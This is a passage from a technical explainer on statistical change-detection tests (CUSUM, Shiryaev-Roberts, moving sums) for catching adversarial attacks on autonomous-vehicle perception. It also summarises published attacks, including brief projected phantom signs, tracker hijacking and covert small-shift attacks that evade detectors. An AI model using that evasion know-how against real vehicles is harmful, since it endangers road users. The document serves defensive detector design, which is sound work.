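Detection delay varies with the noise and with when the attack begins, so comparing tests fairly requires a rule for summarising it. Statisticians mainly use two criteria, both based on the worst moment for the change to occur. *Pollak's criterion* is the average delay for a change at that moment, given that the test has not yet raised a false alarm. *Lorden's criterion* is stricter because it also uses whichever scores before the change would make the average delay longest.

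Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic, but that seems reasonable for attacks, since an attacker who can guess the detector's state might wait for a moment when it would be slow to react. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, similarly describe the measure as forcing a detector to be fast even if the change is adversarially timed to the data.

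For CUSUM, both criteria equal the average delay for an attack that begins just after a reset, when the sum is exactly zero. This is the worst case because any positive sum would already be closer to the alarm threshold. A designer can therefore estimate the worst case by simulating attacks from frame one, without searching through possible histories.

The sum has to climb to about the logarithm of the average run length, and each attacked frame raises it on average by the information per frame. Dividing one by the other gives the central approximation of the field:

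average delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per frame

The table applies the formula at 20 frames a second to bell-curve scores, whose information per frame is half the squared shift.

| Shift in standard deviations | Information per frame | Frames needed at one false alarm an hour | At one per 1,000 hours | At one per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 89 | 145 | 182 |
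| 1 | 0.5 | 22 | 36 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

(These figures count the first attacked frame, so an alarm five frames after onset has used six.)

The formula is approximate. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) gives its relative error as proportional to one over the logarithm of the average run length. The absolute error therefore stays at a few frames however rare false alarms become, which matters when the whole budget is 18 frames. At one false alarm an hour, a more careful approximation, which subtracts part of the climb to account for the resets, gives 19 frames instead of 22 for a one-standard-deviation shift and 5.4 instead of 5.6 for a two-standard-deviation shift.

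The frame budget at 20 m/s is 38 frames for an obstacle at 80 m, 18 at 60 m and 3 at 45 m. If the score shifts by one standard deviation, detection is fast enough at 80 m but too slow at 60 m, even at one false alarm an hour. With a shift of two, the detector can meet the 60 m deadline at one false alarm per 100,000 hours. At 45 m, it needs a shift of about three and a false alarm rate as high as one an hour. Some alarms can come too late even when the average delay is within the budget. With a shift of one and one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the average is about 33 to 36 frames, but roughly a quarter of the alarms would miss the 38-frame deadline. Tests built for a fixed success window address this problem directly.

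Lowering the false alarm rate adds little delay because the delay depends on the rate's logarithm. Making false alarms ten times rarer always takes another 2.3 units of evidence, which means 4.6 more frames at an information of 0.5 per frame and just over one more at an information of 2. A designer with a good score has little reason to accept one false alarm an hour when waiting three more frames would reduce that to one per 1,000 hours.

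Improving the score shortens the delay far more than relaxing the false alarm rate, because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Doubling the shift from one to two standard deviations, for example by halving the noise, reduces the delay from 22 frames to 6. Reaching 6 frames by relaxing the rate instead would mean accepting about 4,400 false alarms an hour, according to the formula. Adding a second score can also shorten the delay. If a lidar check and a camera check each shift by one standard deviation and their noise is independent, their information adds up to 1 per frame, and the delay drops from 22 frames to 11.

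### How far the guarantee extends

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion for delay. Among all tests whose average run length is at least a given value, none has a smaller delay by this criterion than a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that value. Lorden had shown this only in the limit of very rare false alarms. A designer who meets the proof's conditions therefore does not need to look for a faster test by the same criterion.

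The theorem requires that scores be independent from frame to frame, that all clean scores follow one known distribution and all attacked scores another, and that the change be permanent. An attack on a vehicle violates most of these conditions. Under Pollak's criterion, CUSUM is optimal only in the limit as false alarms become rarer. The Shiryaev-Roberts test, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets instead of keeping only the largest, has a stronger guarantee under that criterion, because its delay stays within a constant of the best possible in the same limit.

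The attacked distribution is the hardest of these to know, because the attacker chooses it. Overestimating the shift can delay detection considerably. Suppose a CUSUM is designed for a shift of two standard deviations, with a threshold set for one false alarm an hour. If the real shift is only one standard deviation, attacked frames leave the sum unchanged on average, so it crosses the threshold only when noise happens to push it there. This takes about 35 frames, compared with 19 for a test designed for the right shift. Underestimating the shift adds little delay. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects a shift of two in about 7 frames, compared with 5 or 6 for the ideal test. It is therefore better to design for the weakest attack that the detector must catch.

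A more flexible approach estimates the shift while the test runs. The classical generalised likelihood ratio test refits the attack for every possible onset at each new frame, so its computation grows with time unless the onsets are limited to a recent window. Xie and colleagues instead estimate the attacked distribution from a short window of preceding scores and use that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update, which needs much less computation. They prove that the ratio of their test's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer, if the window grows more slowly than the logarithm of the average run length.

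That result holds in the limit, and a vehicle is far from it. With an average run length of 72,000, the logarithm is about 11, so the window could hold only a few scores. Just after onset, most of those scores are still clean and the estimate is poor. A detector with 38 usable frames probably has time for this learning period, but one with 6 does not. Running two or three CUSUMs side by side, each designed for a different shift, avoids the estimation. Running three at most triples the false alarm rate, and correcting for that adds only about two frames of delay at an information of 0.5, because delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length.

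Clean scores also vary more than the theorem allows, because their distribution differs between rain, darkness and tunnels. Ram and Ramdas studied tests that must meet the false alarm limit under every one of many possible clean distributions. They proved that no such test can have a delay below the logarithm of the average run length divided by the information measured against the closest clean distribution, again in the limit of rare false alarms. When the scores lie between fixed bounds and clean scores are known only to have a mean below some value, they constructed a test that achieves this minimum delay.

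Keeping the false alarm rate low in all weather can make detection much slower. Suppose clean scores average 0 in dry weather and 1 in heavy rain, while attacked scores average 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. An attacked frame then carries 2 units of information against the dry-weather model, but only 0.5 against the rain model. A single test that must hold its false alarm rate on a drive entirely in rain needs about 22 frames to detect an attack, even in dry weather, where a test designed for those conditions would need 6. If the vehicle can reliably tell when it is raining, it can use a separate model for each condition and detect attacks in 6 frames in dry weather. The rain signal should then come from a source the attacker does not control, because faking rain would slow detection.

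### Correlated frames and faster cameras

Correlated noise causes extra false alarms in CUSUM, as it does in a k-of-n rule. Consider a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with a threshold set for one false alarm an hour on the assumption that frames are independent. If half of the noise in each frame carries over to the next, this CUSUM would raise hundreds of false alarms an hour, because it counts each error in a run of similar errors as new evidence.

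The test can allow for this. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension of CUSUM by Lai, which judges each observation in the light of the earlier ones and has the smallest possible delay in the limit. In effect, a high score after another high score counts for less because the detector already expected it. The false alarm rate is then right again, but each frame carries less information. If a fraction r of the noise carries over from frame to frame, the information from a steady shift falls by the factor (1 − r)/(1 + r). With r at 0.5, that is a third. A one-standard-deviation shift then takes about 67 frames instead of 22, and a two-standard-deviation shift about 17 instead of 6. (The sudden jump at onset stands out better against slowly varying noise, which saves two or three frames in the two-standard-deviation case.)

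A faster camera would solve the problem by supplying more frames before the deadline if the noise were independent between frames. Going from 20 to 40 frames a second would then double the information per second and nearly halve the delay in seconds. The average run length for one false alarm an hour would also double, to 144,000 frames, but this would add only 0.7 units to the threshold.

Correlated noise removes almost all of the gain from a higher frame rate, because glare changes no faster when the camera takes more pictures. If half of the noise carries over across 50 milliseconds, about 71% carries over across 25. Each frame at 40 a second then contributes barely more than half as much information as a frame at 20 a second, so doubling the frame rate raises the information per second by only 3%. No frame rate would raise it by more than 4%. A faster camera still shortens the wait for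 the next image, which helps when the detector can use only a few frames. But a second sensor whose errors have other causes adds more evidence than a second image of the same glare.

### An attacker who keeps the change small

The logarithmic law assumes a shift of fixed size, but an attacker who knows about the detector may choose a smaller one. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows the average run length and adapts to it. If the shift shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average run length, or faster, the average delay grows in proportion to the run length rather than its logarithm. The attack then goes undetected for about as long as the detector typically runs between false alarms, so an alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

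This holds for the best possible test by Lorden's criterion, even when it is designed for the exact shift the attacker has chosen. The next table uses the approximations that Ramtin and colleagues proved exact in the limit of small changes. Its values are for normally distributed scores, 20 frames a second and one false alarm an hour.

| Shift in standard deviations | Average frames to alarm | Time |
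|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.9 s |
| 0.5 | 65 | 3.2 s |
| 0.25 | 215 | 11 s |
| 0.1 | 980 | 49 s |
| 0.0037 | 40,600 | 34 min |

The last row corresponds to one over the square root of 72,000. In this range, reducing false alarms starts to add substantial detection delay. An attacker who adapts to a limit ten times stricter stays hidden about ten times as long.

An attacker on the road does not need to go nearly that far. With 38 frames before the deadline, the average detection delay is too long for any shift below about 0.7 standard deviations, and with 18 frames it is too long even for a shift of one standard deviation. It matters more whether such a small shift can still do damage. Ramtin and colleagues measure the damage that accumulates until the alarm. In their main example, this is the total shift added over all frames, which is greatest at about the point where the attack becomes covert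 and grows with the square root of the average run length.

This model suits some attacks on vehicles better than others. A slight bias in the perceived lane position can accumulate until the vehicle leaves its lane, although a controller with another source of position data may correct it. Guo and colleagues found that a false position shift had to stay below 2 cm to escape their detector, and argued that the robot's control loop kept such errors from building up. A hiding attack, by contrast, must push the confidence for a real object below the level at which perception reports it, and a weaker attack leaves the object visible. The attacker cannot do this while barely changing the per-frame score if the score responds to the disappearance itself, for example because the lidar still detects a car that the camera misses. If the score responds only to odd textures in the image, the attacker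 can try to find a patch with an ordinary texture.

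## Choosing a test when a late alarm counts as a miss

Average delay is a poor basis for choosing a test when a late alarm counts as a miss. Suppose a detector must raise the alarm within six attacked frames to prevent a collision. One test always raises it on the seventh frame. Another raises it on the third frame in 70% of attacks and on the fortieth in the other 30%. The first test has the shorter average delay, 7 frames against about 14, but it never prevents a collision, while the second does so in 70% of attacks.

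*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* points out that a late alarm is still useful when air or water is polluted, but not once a threat has hit its target. CUSUM is therefore not necessarily the right choice when a late alarm counts as a miss, even though it has the smallest worst-case average delay.

The alternative is to fix the success window and average run length, then choose the test most likely to raise an alarm inside the window, given that no false alarm came before the attack. All alarms inside the window count equally, and an alarm even one frame late counts as a miss. This simplifies the physics, since a slightly late alarm still softens the impact, but it is closer to the designer's problem than average delay is.

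Most of the results below also assume that the attack lasts the whole window, so the designer should set the window to the number of usable frames.

### A window of one frame

Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, trace this aim to Bojdecki, who treated the moment of change as random with a known distribution. He looked for the rule most likely to stop within a set distance of that moment. Because he counted an alarm that came too early as a failure too, he set no separate limit on false alarms. Moustakides later dropped the known distribution and again limited false alarms through the average run length. He found the exact solution for a window of one frame, where only an alarm on the first attacked frame counts.

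The solution is Shewhart's single-frame rule, which raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the current frame exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is chosen so that a clean frame exceeds it with probability one over the average run length. Gathering evidence over several frames was faster in many earlier examples, but here the detector can catch an attack in time only if it begins in the current frame. All earlier frames are clean whether or not such an attack begins, so if frames are independent, their scores give no information about whether one has.

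The rule is optimal even for the worst-case onset and the worst-case preceding scores. The rule has no memory, so an attacker gains nothing by timing the onset. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (Heydari and Tajer, 2018) proved that the rule stays optimal when several separate attacks may occur and the detector needs to catch only one.

The optimal rule can still perform poorly. For normally distributed scores and one false alarm an hour, its threshold is about 4.19 standard deviations. An attack that shifts the score by one standard deviation exceeds this threshold on its first frame 0.07% of the time, and one that shifts it by three does so 12% of the time.

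### The truncated Shiryaev-Roberts test

Once the window has two or more frames, recent scores become useful again. For this case, Tajer and Heydari derived a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts test that adds up the likelihood ratios only for onsets whose windows are still open. If L is the likelihood ratio of a single frame, t the current frame and w the window length, the statistic is:

W = L(t) + L(t)L(t−1) + … + L(t)L(t−1)…L(t−w+1)

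The first term is the evidence that an attack began in the current frame, the second is the evidence that it began one frame earlier, and so on for w terms. The test adds these terms because an alarm now would be in time for any of these onsets. CUSUM instead keeps only the largest term.

For a two-frame window, the statistic is L(t) × (1 + L(t−1)), where L is a frame's likelihood ratio. A neutral previous frame, with a ratio of 1, doubles the current ratio. A previous ratio of 9 multiplies it by 10, so the same current frame produces a statistic five times as large.

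The exactly optimal test has a stopping boundary that depends on the last w − 1 likelihood ratios, rather than a fixed threshold on this statistic. This is because a suspicious frame strengthens the case for an immediate alarm but also makes waiting more attractive, since its likelihood ratio will multiply the next one. A computer can calculate the boundary in advance by comparing the value of stopping now with the expected value of continuing, less a fixed penalty for each further frame. With a two-frame window, the boundary is a single threshold on the current frame, and this threshold falls as the previous frame's likelihood ratio rises.

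This calculation quickly becomes too large as the window gets longer. The boundary for a six-frame window depends on five ratios, and a grid with 100 values for each would have ten billion points. Tajer and Heydari consider the exact calculation practical for two frames and possibly three, so longer windows need approximations.

The 2026 paper proves that the test is exactly optimal for every window length, but only for an average probability of success. The average runs over all frames at which the attack could begin, each weighted by the chance that the detector reaches it without a false alarm. This is the chance of catching an attack that begins at a random moment while the detector is running. But an attacker need not choose a random moment, and for the worst onset, the proof gives only an upper limit on what any test can achieve with a window of two or more frames. An earlier conference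 version claimed that the test reaches this limit, but the 2026 paper no longer does. In one of its simulations, the probability of detection stayed between about 0.21 and 0.23 wherever the attack began, so the test may come close to the limit in practice.

A simpler version uses a constant boundary. Its average run length is at least as large as the boundary, so a boundary of 72,000 guarantees at most one false alarm an hour on average. In the example drive, the attack began at frame 13. The six-frame statistic was about 9,100 at frame 17 and about 485,000 at frame 18, so the alarm came on the sixth attacked frame, the last on which an alarm counts as a detection. CUSUM raised its alarm on the same frame. The single-frame rule with its threshold at 4.19 would have missed this attack, because the highest score on an attacked frame was 3.0.

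### What the simulations show

Tajer and Heydari compared four tests for a two-frame window and a shift of one standard deviation. They measured the lowest probability of detection among five onset times, from the first frame to the fortieth. The next table has their results for an average run length near 100 frames.

| Test | Probability of an alarm within two frames |
|---|---|
| Truncated Shiryaev-Roberts | 0.192 |
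| Shewhart | 0.176 |
| CUSUM | 0.099 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | 0.023 |

The ranking differs sharply from the one for average delay. CUSUM does worse than the single-frame rule because its threshold suits a test that can accumulate evidence over any number of frames. Its statistic starts at zero and seldom reaches that threshold in two frames. The full Shiryaev-Roberts test has the same problem to a greater degree. When false alarms were more frequent, at an average run length near 20, the differences almost vanished, with 0.455 for the truncated test, 0.452 for Shewhart and 0.432 for CUSUM.

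At 20 frames a second, an average run length of 100 means a false alarm every five seconds on average, which is far too often to be usable. At one false alarm an hour, the single-frame rule would catch about 0.14% of these attacks within two frames, and adding the two scores would catch about 0.3%. No test makes a two-frame window workable for a shift this weak.

In another simulation, the attack left the mean of the scores unchanged but reduced their standard deviation from 1 to 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a single frame could not exceed 5, so a CUSUM starting from zero could reach at most 3.2 (twice the logarithm of 5) in two frames. With any higher threshold, it could not detect an attack in the first two frames. As false alarms became rarer, the worst-case detection probabilities of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts fell to essentially zero, while that of the truncated test remained substantial.

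A designer can create the same problem by capping the evidence each frame can add. With three usable frames, a CUSUM threshold of 9.5 and a starting sum of zero, any cap below about 3.2 would rule out detection in time, so the cap and the window have to be set together.

The varying boundary itself brings a smaller benefit. For a three-frame window and exponentially distributed scores, Tajer and Heydari found that it raised the worst-case detection probability from 0.826 to 0.888 at an average run length near 50, and from 0.687 to 0.734 near 100. The difference was small near 200. If that trend continues to 72,000, a designer would give up little detection probability by using the constant boundary, but they only tested run lengths far below that.

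### How much evidence fits in the window

Whether any test can succeed depends mainly on one ratio:

(window × information per frame) / ln(average run length)

The numerator of the ratio is the evidence an attack is expected to supply within the window. The denominator is roughly the evidence needed for an alarm, as in the logarithmic delay law. If the ratio is 1, the average delay is about as long as the window.

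Tajer and Heydari proved that when the ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin, the constant-boundary test's probability of success approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer, even for the worst onset. The window must grow with the logarithm of the average run length to keep the ratio steady. In their simulations of a one-standard-deviation shift, the chance of gathering enough evidence in time rose with the average run length when the ratio was above 1, fell when it was below 1, and stayed in between when it was exactly 1. The theorem covers only ratios above 1, so the results for other ratios come from simulation alone.

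The chance of detection approaches certainty slowly as the ratio r increases, so a ratio slightly above 1 does not ensure detection. For bell-curve scores, the expected surplus of evidence at the end of the window, in standard deviations, is (r − 1) × √(ln(average run length) / 2r). At one false alarm an hour and a ratio of 1.5, the surplus is just under one standard deviation, and noise would still leave the evidence short of the alarm threshold in about one attack in six.

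The theorem's guarantee also holds for a CUSUM whose threshold is the logarithm of the same boundary, because the proof relies only on the evidence gathered since the true onset, which CUSUM also counts. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the truncated test to CUSUM. The choice between them matters more when the ratio is near or below 1, where the theorem does not apply.

The deadline or the attacker sets the length of the window, so the vehicle cannot extend it. Making false alarms rarer therefore lowers the ratio and, with it, the chance of detection. It would only add some delay if time were unlimited.

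### Moving sums and limited windows

The *finite moving average* is a simpler test than the truncated one. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last w frames and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. For bell-curve scores of equal width, this amounts to adding up the scores themselves. The ten-frame average in the example drive was a test of this kind.

A *window-limited CUSUM* adds up the evidence since each possible onset within the last w frames and keeps the largest total, which amounts to running moving sums of every length up to w. The choice between these tests depends on what the designer knows about the duration of an attack. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* derives all three common tests from the same principle, finding the attack that best explains the scores. The result is ordinary CUSUM if the designer knows nothing about the duration,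 window-limited CUSUM if the designer knows an upper limit, and the moving sum if the designer knows the exact duration.

In *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017) studied the moving sum for satellite navigation, where standards prescribe how quickly a receiver must warn its user. They cite earlier work showing that for a shift in the mean of bell-curve scores, the best window-limited CUSUM reduces to a moving sum over the full window. This result compares the moving sum only with other window-limited CUSUMs, not with all possible tests.

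*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* calls the general problem very difficult for any fixed window longer than one frame, and instead solves a version in which the window length is random. If the window has the same chance of closing after each frame, the optimal test is CUSUM with a small constant subtracted from each log-likelihood ratio. The subtraction accounts for the chance that, if an attack began some time ago, its window has already closed.

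The same paper compared the modified CUSUM with a moving sum, using a shift of two standard deviations and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 frames. At 20 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every 17 minutes. The modified CUSUM detected 61% of changes and the moving sum 50% when windows averaged ten frames, and 37% and 35% when they averaged five. When the window length was fixed and both tests were tuned to it, the moving sum did better. The later truncated Shiryaev-Roberts test solves the average-probability version of the fixed-window problem, but the worst-case version remains open for windows of two or more frames.

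The moving sum also suits a vehicle because its designer does not have to guess how strong the attack will be. With bell-curve scores, its threshold depends only on clean driving, whereas CUSUM detects attacks more slowly if its designer overestimates the shift. However, the designer of a moving sum does have to guess how long the attack will last. A six-frame sum with a threshold of 10.3 gives about one false alarm an hour, but it often misses a three-frame attack with a shift of three, which adds only 9 on average. A three-frame sum with the same false alarm rate would catch about 84% of such attacks.

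Some detectors use even less history. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, check whether each new measurement is close to a weighted average of the last few, after allowing for the system's normal motion. They designed the check for intermittent attackers and reported performance comparable to a CUSUM-based test. Their experiments used simulated linear systems, which are much more predictable than a camera's view of a street.

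The average run length can be misleading when attacks and windows are short. A detector that stayed silent for the first hour of every drive and then raised a false alarm every few frames would still average more than 72,000 frames before its first false alarm. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* therefore limits the chance of a false alarm in any stretch of a given length, provided that none has occurred before it. A limit on this chance is interchangeable with a limit on the average run length for the single-frame rule, and approximately so for CUSUM. One false alarm an hour then corresponds to about a 1.7% chance in any given minute. This equivalence may not hold for the moving sum, so its designer should check the chance of a false alarm directly on recordings of driving without attacks.

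### Six frames at one false alarm an hour

The next table compares three of these tests for a success window of six frames, or 0.3 seconds, and an average run length of about 72,000. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack lasts at least six frames. The CUSUM starts from zero and is designed for the actual shift.

| Shift in standard deviations | Ratio of available to required evidence | Single-frame rule | CUSUM (estimate) | Six-frame sum |
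|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 2% | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8% | 73% | 76% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 53% | over 99% | over 99% |

The single-frame rule has a threshold of 4.19. With a shift of one, an attacked frame must be 3.19 standard deviations above its own mean to reach it, which happens about 7 times in 10,000. The chance that at least one of six frames does so is 0.4%. Under the same attack, the six-frame sum has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of √6, or 2.45. To reach its threshold of 10.3, the sum must be 1.74 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 4% of the time.

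Summing the frames makes detection of the weakest attack in the table ten times as likely, but 96% of those attacks are still missed. Summing helps most for shifts between 1.5 and 3, where the single-frame rule misses about half of the attacks or more and the sum catches anywhere from a substantial share to nearly all of them. CUSUM performs almost as well as the sum at shifts of 1.5 and above. At a shift of 3, it also raises its alarm about one frame earlier on average, which doesn't improve its score under the success window but would give a vehicle more time to brake.

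With a stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the six-frame sum detects 26% of attacks with a shift of two, compared with 76% before. It still detects about 96% of attacks with a shift of three.

The figures for the sum depend on two approximations. First, the threshold treats successive sums as independent, although neighbouring sums share five of their six frames. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and the average wait for the first one is longer than an hour. Second, the detection probability counts only the sum that ends on the sixth attacked frame, although an earlier one might already have crossed the threshold. Egea-Roca and colleagues proved that the first approximation gives an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm in any interval, and the second gives an upper limit on the chance of a miss. A threshold set by simulation would be slightly lower and catch somewhat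 more attacks.

The error from assuming that noise is independent from frame to frame is in the other direction and matters much more. If half of the noise in each frame carries over to the next, the standard deviation of a six-frame sum rises from 2.45 to 3.75. After the designer raises the threshold to compensate, the sum detects about 16% of attacks with a shift of two instead of 76%, and about 73% with a shift of three instead of over 99%.

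### A guarantee for missed detections

These calculations need the distribution of attacked scores, which a designer rarely knows. *OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) instead uses recorded differences between a system's measurements and a model's predictions, both in normal operation and under attack. Around each of the two sets of recordings, the method takes all distributions within a chosen optimal transport distance, which is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It then picks the pair, one from each group, that is hardest to tell apart, and feeds the logarithm of their ratio into a CUSUM as the score.

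They also provide a bound on late detection that holds for a finite number of samples. If h is the alarm threshold, the chance that the first d attacked samples pass without an alarm is at most:

exp(θh − dc)

Here θ is a positive number the designer can choose, and c measures how reliably attacked samples raise the score. Formally, the average of exp(−θ × score) over an attacked sample must be at most exp(−c), whatever the earlier samples were. The chance of a miss therefore falls exponentially with the number of samples, once there are enough to overcome the threshold.

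For normally distributed scores, the best choice of θ gives the bound exp(−(dI − h)² / 4dI), where I is the information per frame. The bound is useful only when dI is greater than h, which is the same as a ratio above 1 when h is the logarithm of the average run length. With a threshold of 11.2, six frames and a shift of three, the bound guarantees that CUSUM detects at least 90% of attacks, and CUSUM actually detects more than 99%. With a shift of two, the bound guarantees detection of little more than 1%, although CUSUM would still detect most attacks.

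Das and Ganguly combine this detection bound with a bound on false alarms to find thresholds that satisfy both limits. The false alarm bound is much too loose for a long drive because it assumes only that clean samples do not raise the score on average. It does not use the downward drift that keeps a well-designed CUSUM near zero. For a shift of one standard deviation, this bound would require a threshold of about 890 to limit the chance of a false alarm in an hour to 50%. An attack would then need around 1,800 frames, or a minute and a half, to set off the alarm. Das and Ganguly themselves set the threshold by simulating normal operation and use the detection bound to check the resulting delay.

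The method learns from examples of attacks, although its paper describes it as free of assumptions about the attacker. The bound on missed detections holds only if every attacked sample meets the condition on c. An attacker who alternates strong and weak frames, or invents an attack unlike the recorded ones, may break that condition. The numerical tests used a model of four connected water tanks, so they don't show whether the bound holds for the output of a vehicle's perception system.

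### More sensors instead of more frames

When the window is too short for one sensor to provide enough evidence, a designer can add sensors. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studies a detector that applies the single-frame rule to readings from several sensors, while an attacker uses limited resources to make the abnormal readings look more normal. It calculates how many sensors are needed to keep the worst-case chance of failing to detect the attack within a set number of time slots below an acceptable level. The calculation assumes that the attacker's resource limits are known and that readings follow bell curves whose mean the attack shifts.

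A simplified case, in which the attacker does not adapt, shows the size of the trade-off between the number of sensors and detection time. Suppose an attack shifts each sensor's score by one standard deviation and the sensors' errors are independent. Adding up the scores of n sensors and rescaling the total gives a shift of √n standard deviations. At one false alarm an hour, the single-frame rule needs 16 sensors to detect 95% of attacks within six frames. If the detector also adds up the scores across the six frames, 6 sensors are enough. Detecting 95% of attacks in a single frame requires 35 sensors.

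With the moving sum, the number of sensors multiplied by the number of frames has to be about 35 in this example. A vehicle with three usable frames would need 12 sensors of this quality. Few vehicles have that many independent checks on the same object, so improving each check is usually more realistic. If the shift per sensor doubles, the required number falls by a factor of four, to 3 sensors over three frames.

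Sensors with independent errors may still share a weakness, since a printed patch that deceives one camera may well deceive the camera beside it. If the attack leaves a sensor's score unchanged, that sensor adds only noise to the sum.

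## How briefly an attack has to fool the vehicle

Some attacks in published tests needed even less than a six-frame success window. How long an attack must last depends on what the vehicle does with the error. If the vehicle brakes as soon as it detects a pedestrian, or stores a road sign in memory, a brief error can have a lasting effect. A steering error usually has to continue until the car leaves its lane. A gradual drift does harm only because tiny errors add up.

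*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) counts an attack as successful if it causes a hazard before the driver or the system has finished responding. The attack may have stopped long before then.

### Phantoms lasting a fraction of a second

In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers projected false speed limit signs in view of a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera that reads road signs. A 100-millisecond projection fooled it, but shorter ones did not, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

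In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used projectors and digital billboards to show brief images to two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Mobileye 630 and the one in a Tesla Model X. According to the security company Kaspersky, the Mobileye responded to images shown for about 125 milliseconds and the Tesla to images shown for about 400 milliseconds. At 20 frames a second, that is two or three frames for the Mobileye and eight for the Tesla.

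Accounts of the Tesla figure differ. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* gives 0.42 seconds. In *Demo*, a short 2021 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, a stop sign appeared in nine consecutive frames of a billboard advertisement, for 500 milliseconds in all, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. But according to the summary on Nassi and colleagues' project page, a 125-millisecond stop sign was enough to stop the Tesla. This may be a mix-up of the two products' thresholds. At 125 milliseconds, a detector would have two or three attacked frames to work with instead of eight.

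These thresholds partly reflect how long each system waits before treating an object as real. A system that waits 0.4 seconds ignores phantoms that last less time than that, but at 20 m/s the vehicle travels 8 m before it responds to a real pedestrian. A longer wait helps an attack detector because the attacker has to keep the phantom visible for more frames.

The Tesla acted on the camera image even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that the phantoms had no depth. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it followed a "better safe than sorry" policy. A detector could have used the disagreement between the camera and the other sensors as a per-frame score.

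These results describe products from around 2020, and later products may behave differently. *PHANTOM* (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to test a different attack, distorted images that take effect only at close range. In sunny and cloudy weather, the attack always succeeded once the vehicle was within 7 to 8 m. A vehicle at 20 m/s covers 8 m in 0.4 seconds, so a detector would again have about eight attacked frames.

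*PaniCar* (2025) studied the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, which can make driver-assistance systems behave wrongly. An attacker could switch such lights on whenever a chosen car approaches. If the disturbance comes and goes with the flashes, a rule that requires several suspicious frames in a row could miss it.

### A false track that outlasts the attack

A tracker can prolong an error well beyond the attack that caused it. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, using 20 driving videos recorded at 30 frames a second. With the recommended settings, their tracker accepts a new object after detecting it steadily for 6 frames and deletes a lost one after 60 frames without a detection. An attack that only suppresses a car's detections would therefore have to keep working for 60 frames, or two seconds, to guarantee that the tracker deletes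 the car.

*Tracker hijacking* is much quicker, taking two to three frames on average. The attack makes the detected box appear slightly out of place, and the tracker infers a false velocity from it. When normal detections return, the tracker has moved its estimate too far away to match them to the old track. The attack succeeded nearly every time with three frames, and in 30% or 50% of cases with one, depending on a tracker setting. Suppressing the detections for a similarly short time worked in at most about 25% of cases.

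The harm depends on the direction of the false movement. If a parked car seems to pull into the lane, its false track can last for two seconds after the attack. Under the earlier assumptions for phantom braking, two seconds of braking would close the gap to the car behind by about 18 m, so a car following at 20 m would narrowly avoid a collision.

If the car ahead seems to leave the lane instead, the real car is missing from the tracker's output for only 6 frames, or 0.2 seconds. In the highway simulations described at the start, emergency braking came late when the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds. A single hijacking might therefore be too short to delay that controller's braking, though another controller could be more sensitive.

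Jia and colleagues altered recorded video and did not test a printed patch on a road. The tracker they attacked matched boxes by overlap alone. They expect the approach to work against trackers that also compare appearance, but did not test this.

### Signs that the car remembers

Some cars keep a road sign in memory for much longer than two seconds. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial vehicles from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They showed each stationary car a genuine sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, even if it had been visible for only one second. The fourth had lost it within 20 seconds.

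In what the researchers call *spatial memorization*, the car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. A false sign then has to fool the car at only one of the moments when it could store a sign, whereas an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed at all of them. If there are five such moments and an attack has an independent 50% chance at each, a false sign succeeds about 97% of the time and a hiding attack about 3%.

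Wang and colleagues also tested attacks from three earlier papers that aim to hide signs from recognition systems, using 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The earlier papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar recognition models. Memory may explain part of the difference, but the commercial systems probably also differ from the models the patches were designed for.

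The test speed may also have made it harder to hide the sign. The cars drove at 5 mph from about 50 m away, which gave them over 20 seconds to detect it. At 20 m/s they would have had 2.5 seconds. An attack detector could still receive up to 50 attacked frames in that time, but it would need to raise its alarm early enough for the car to stop.

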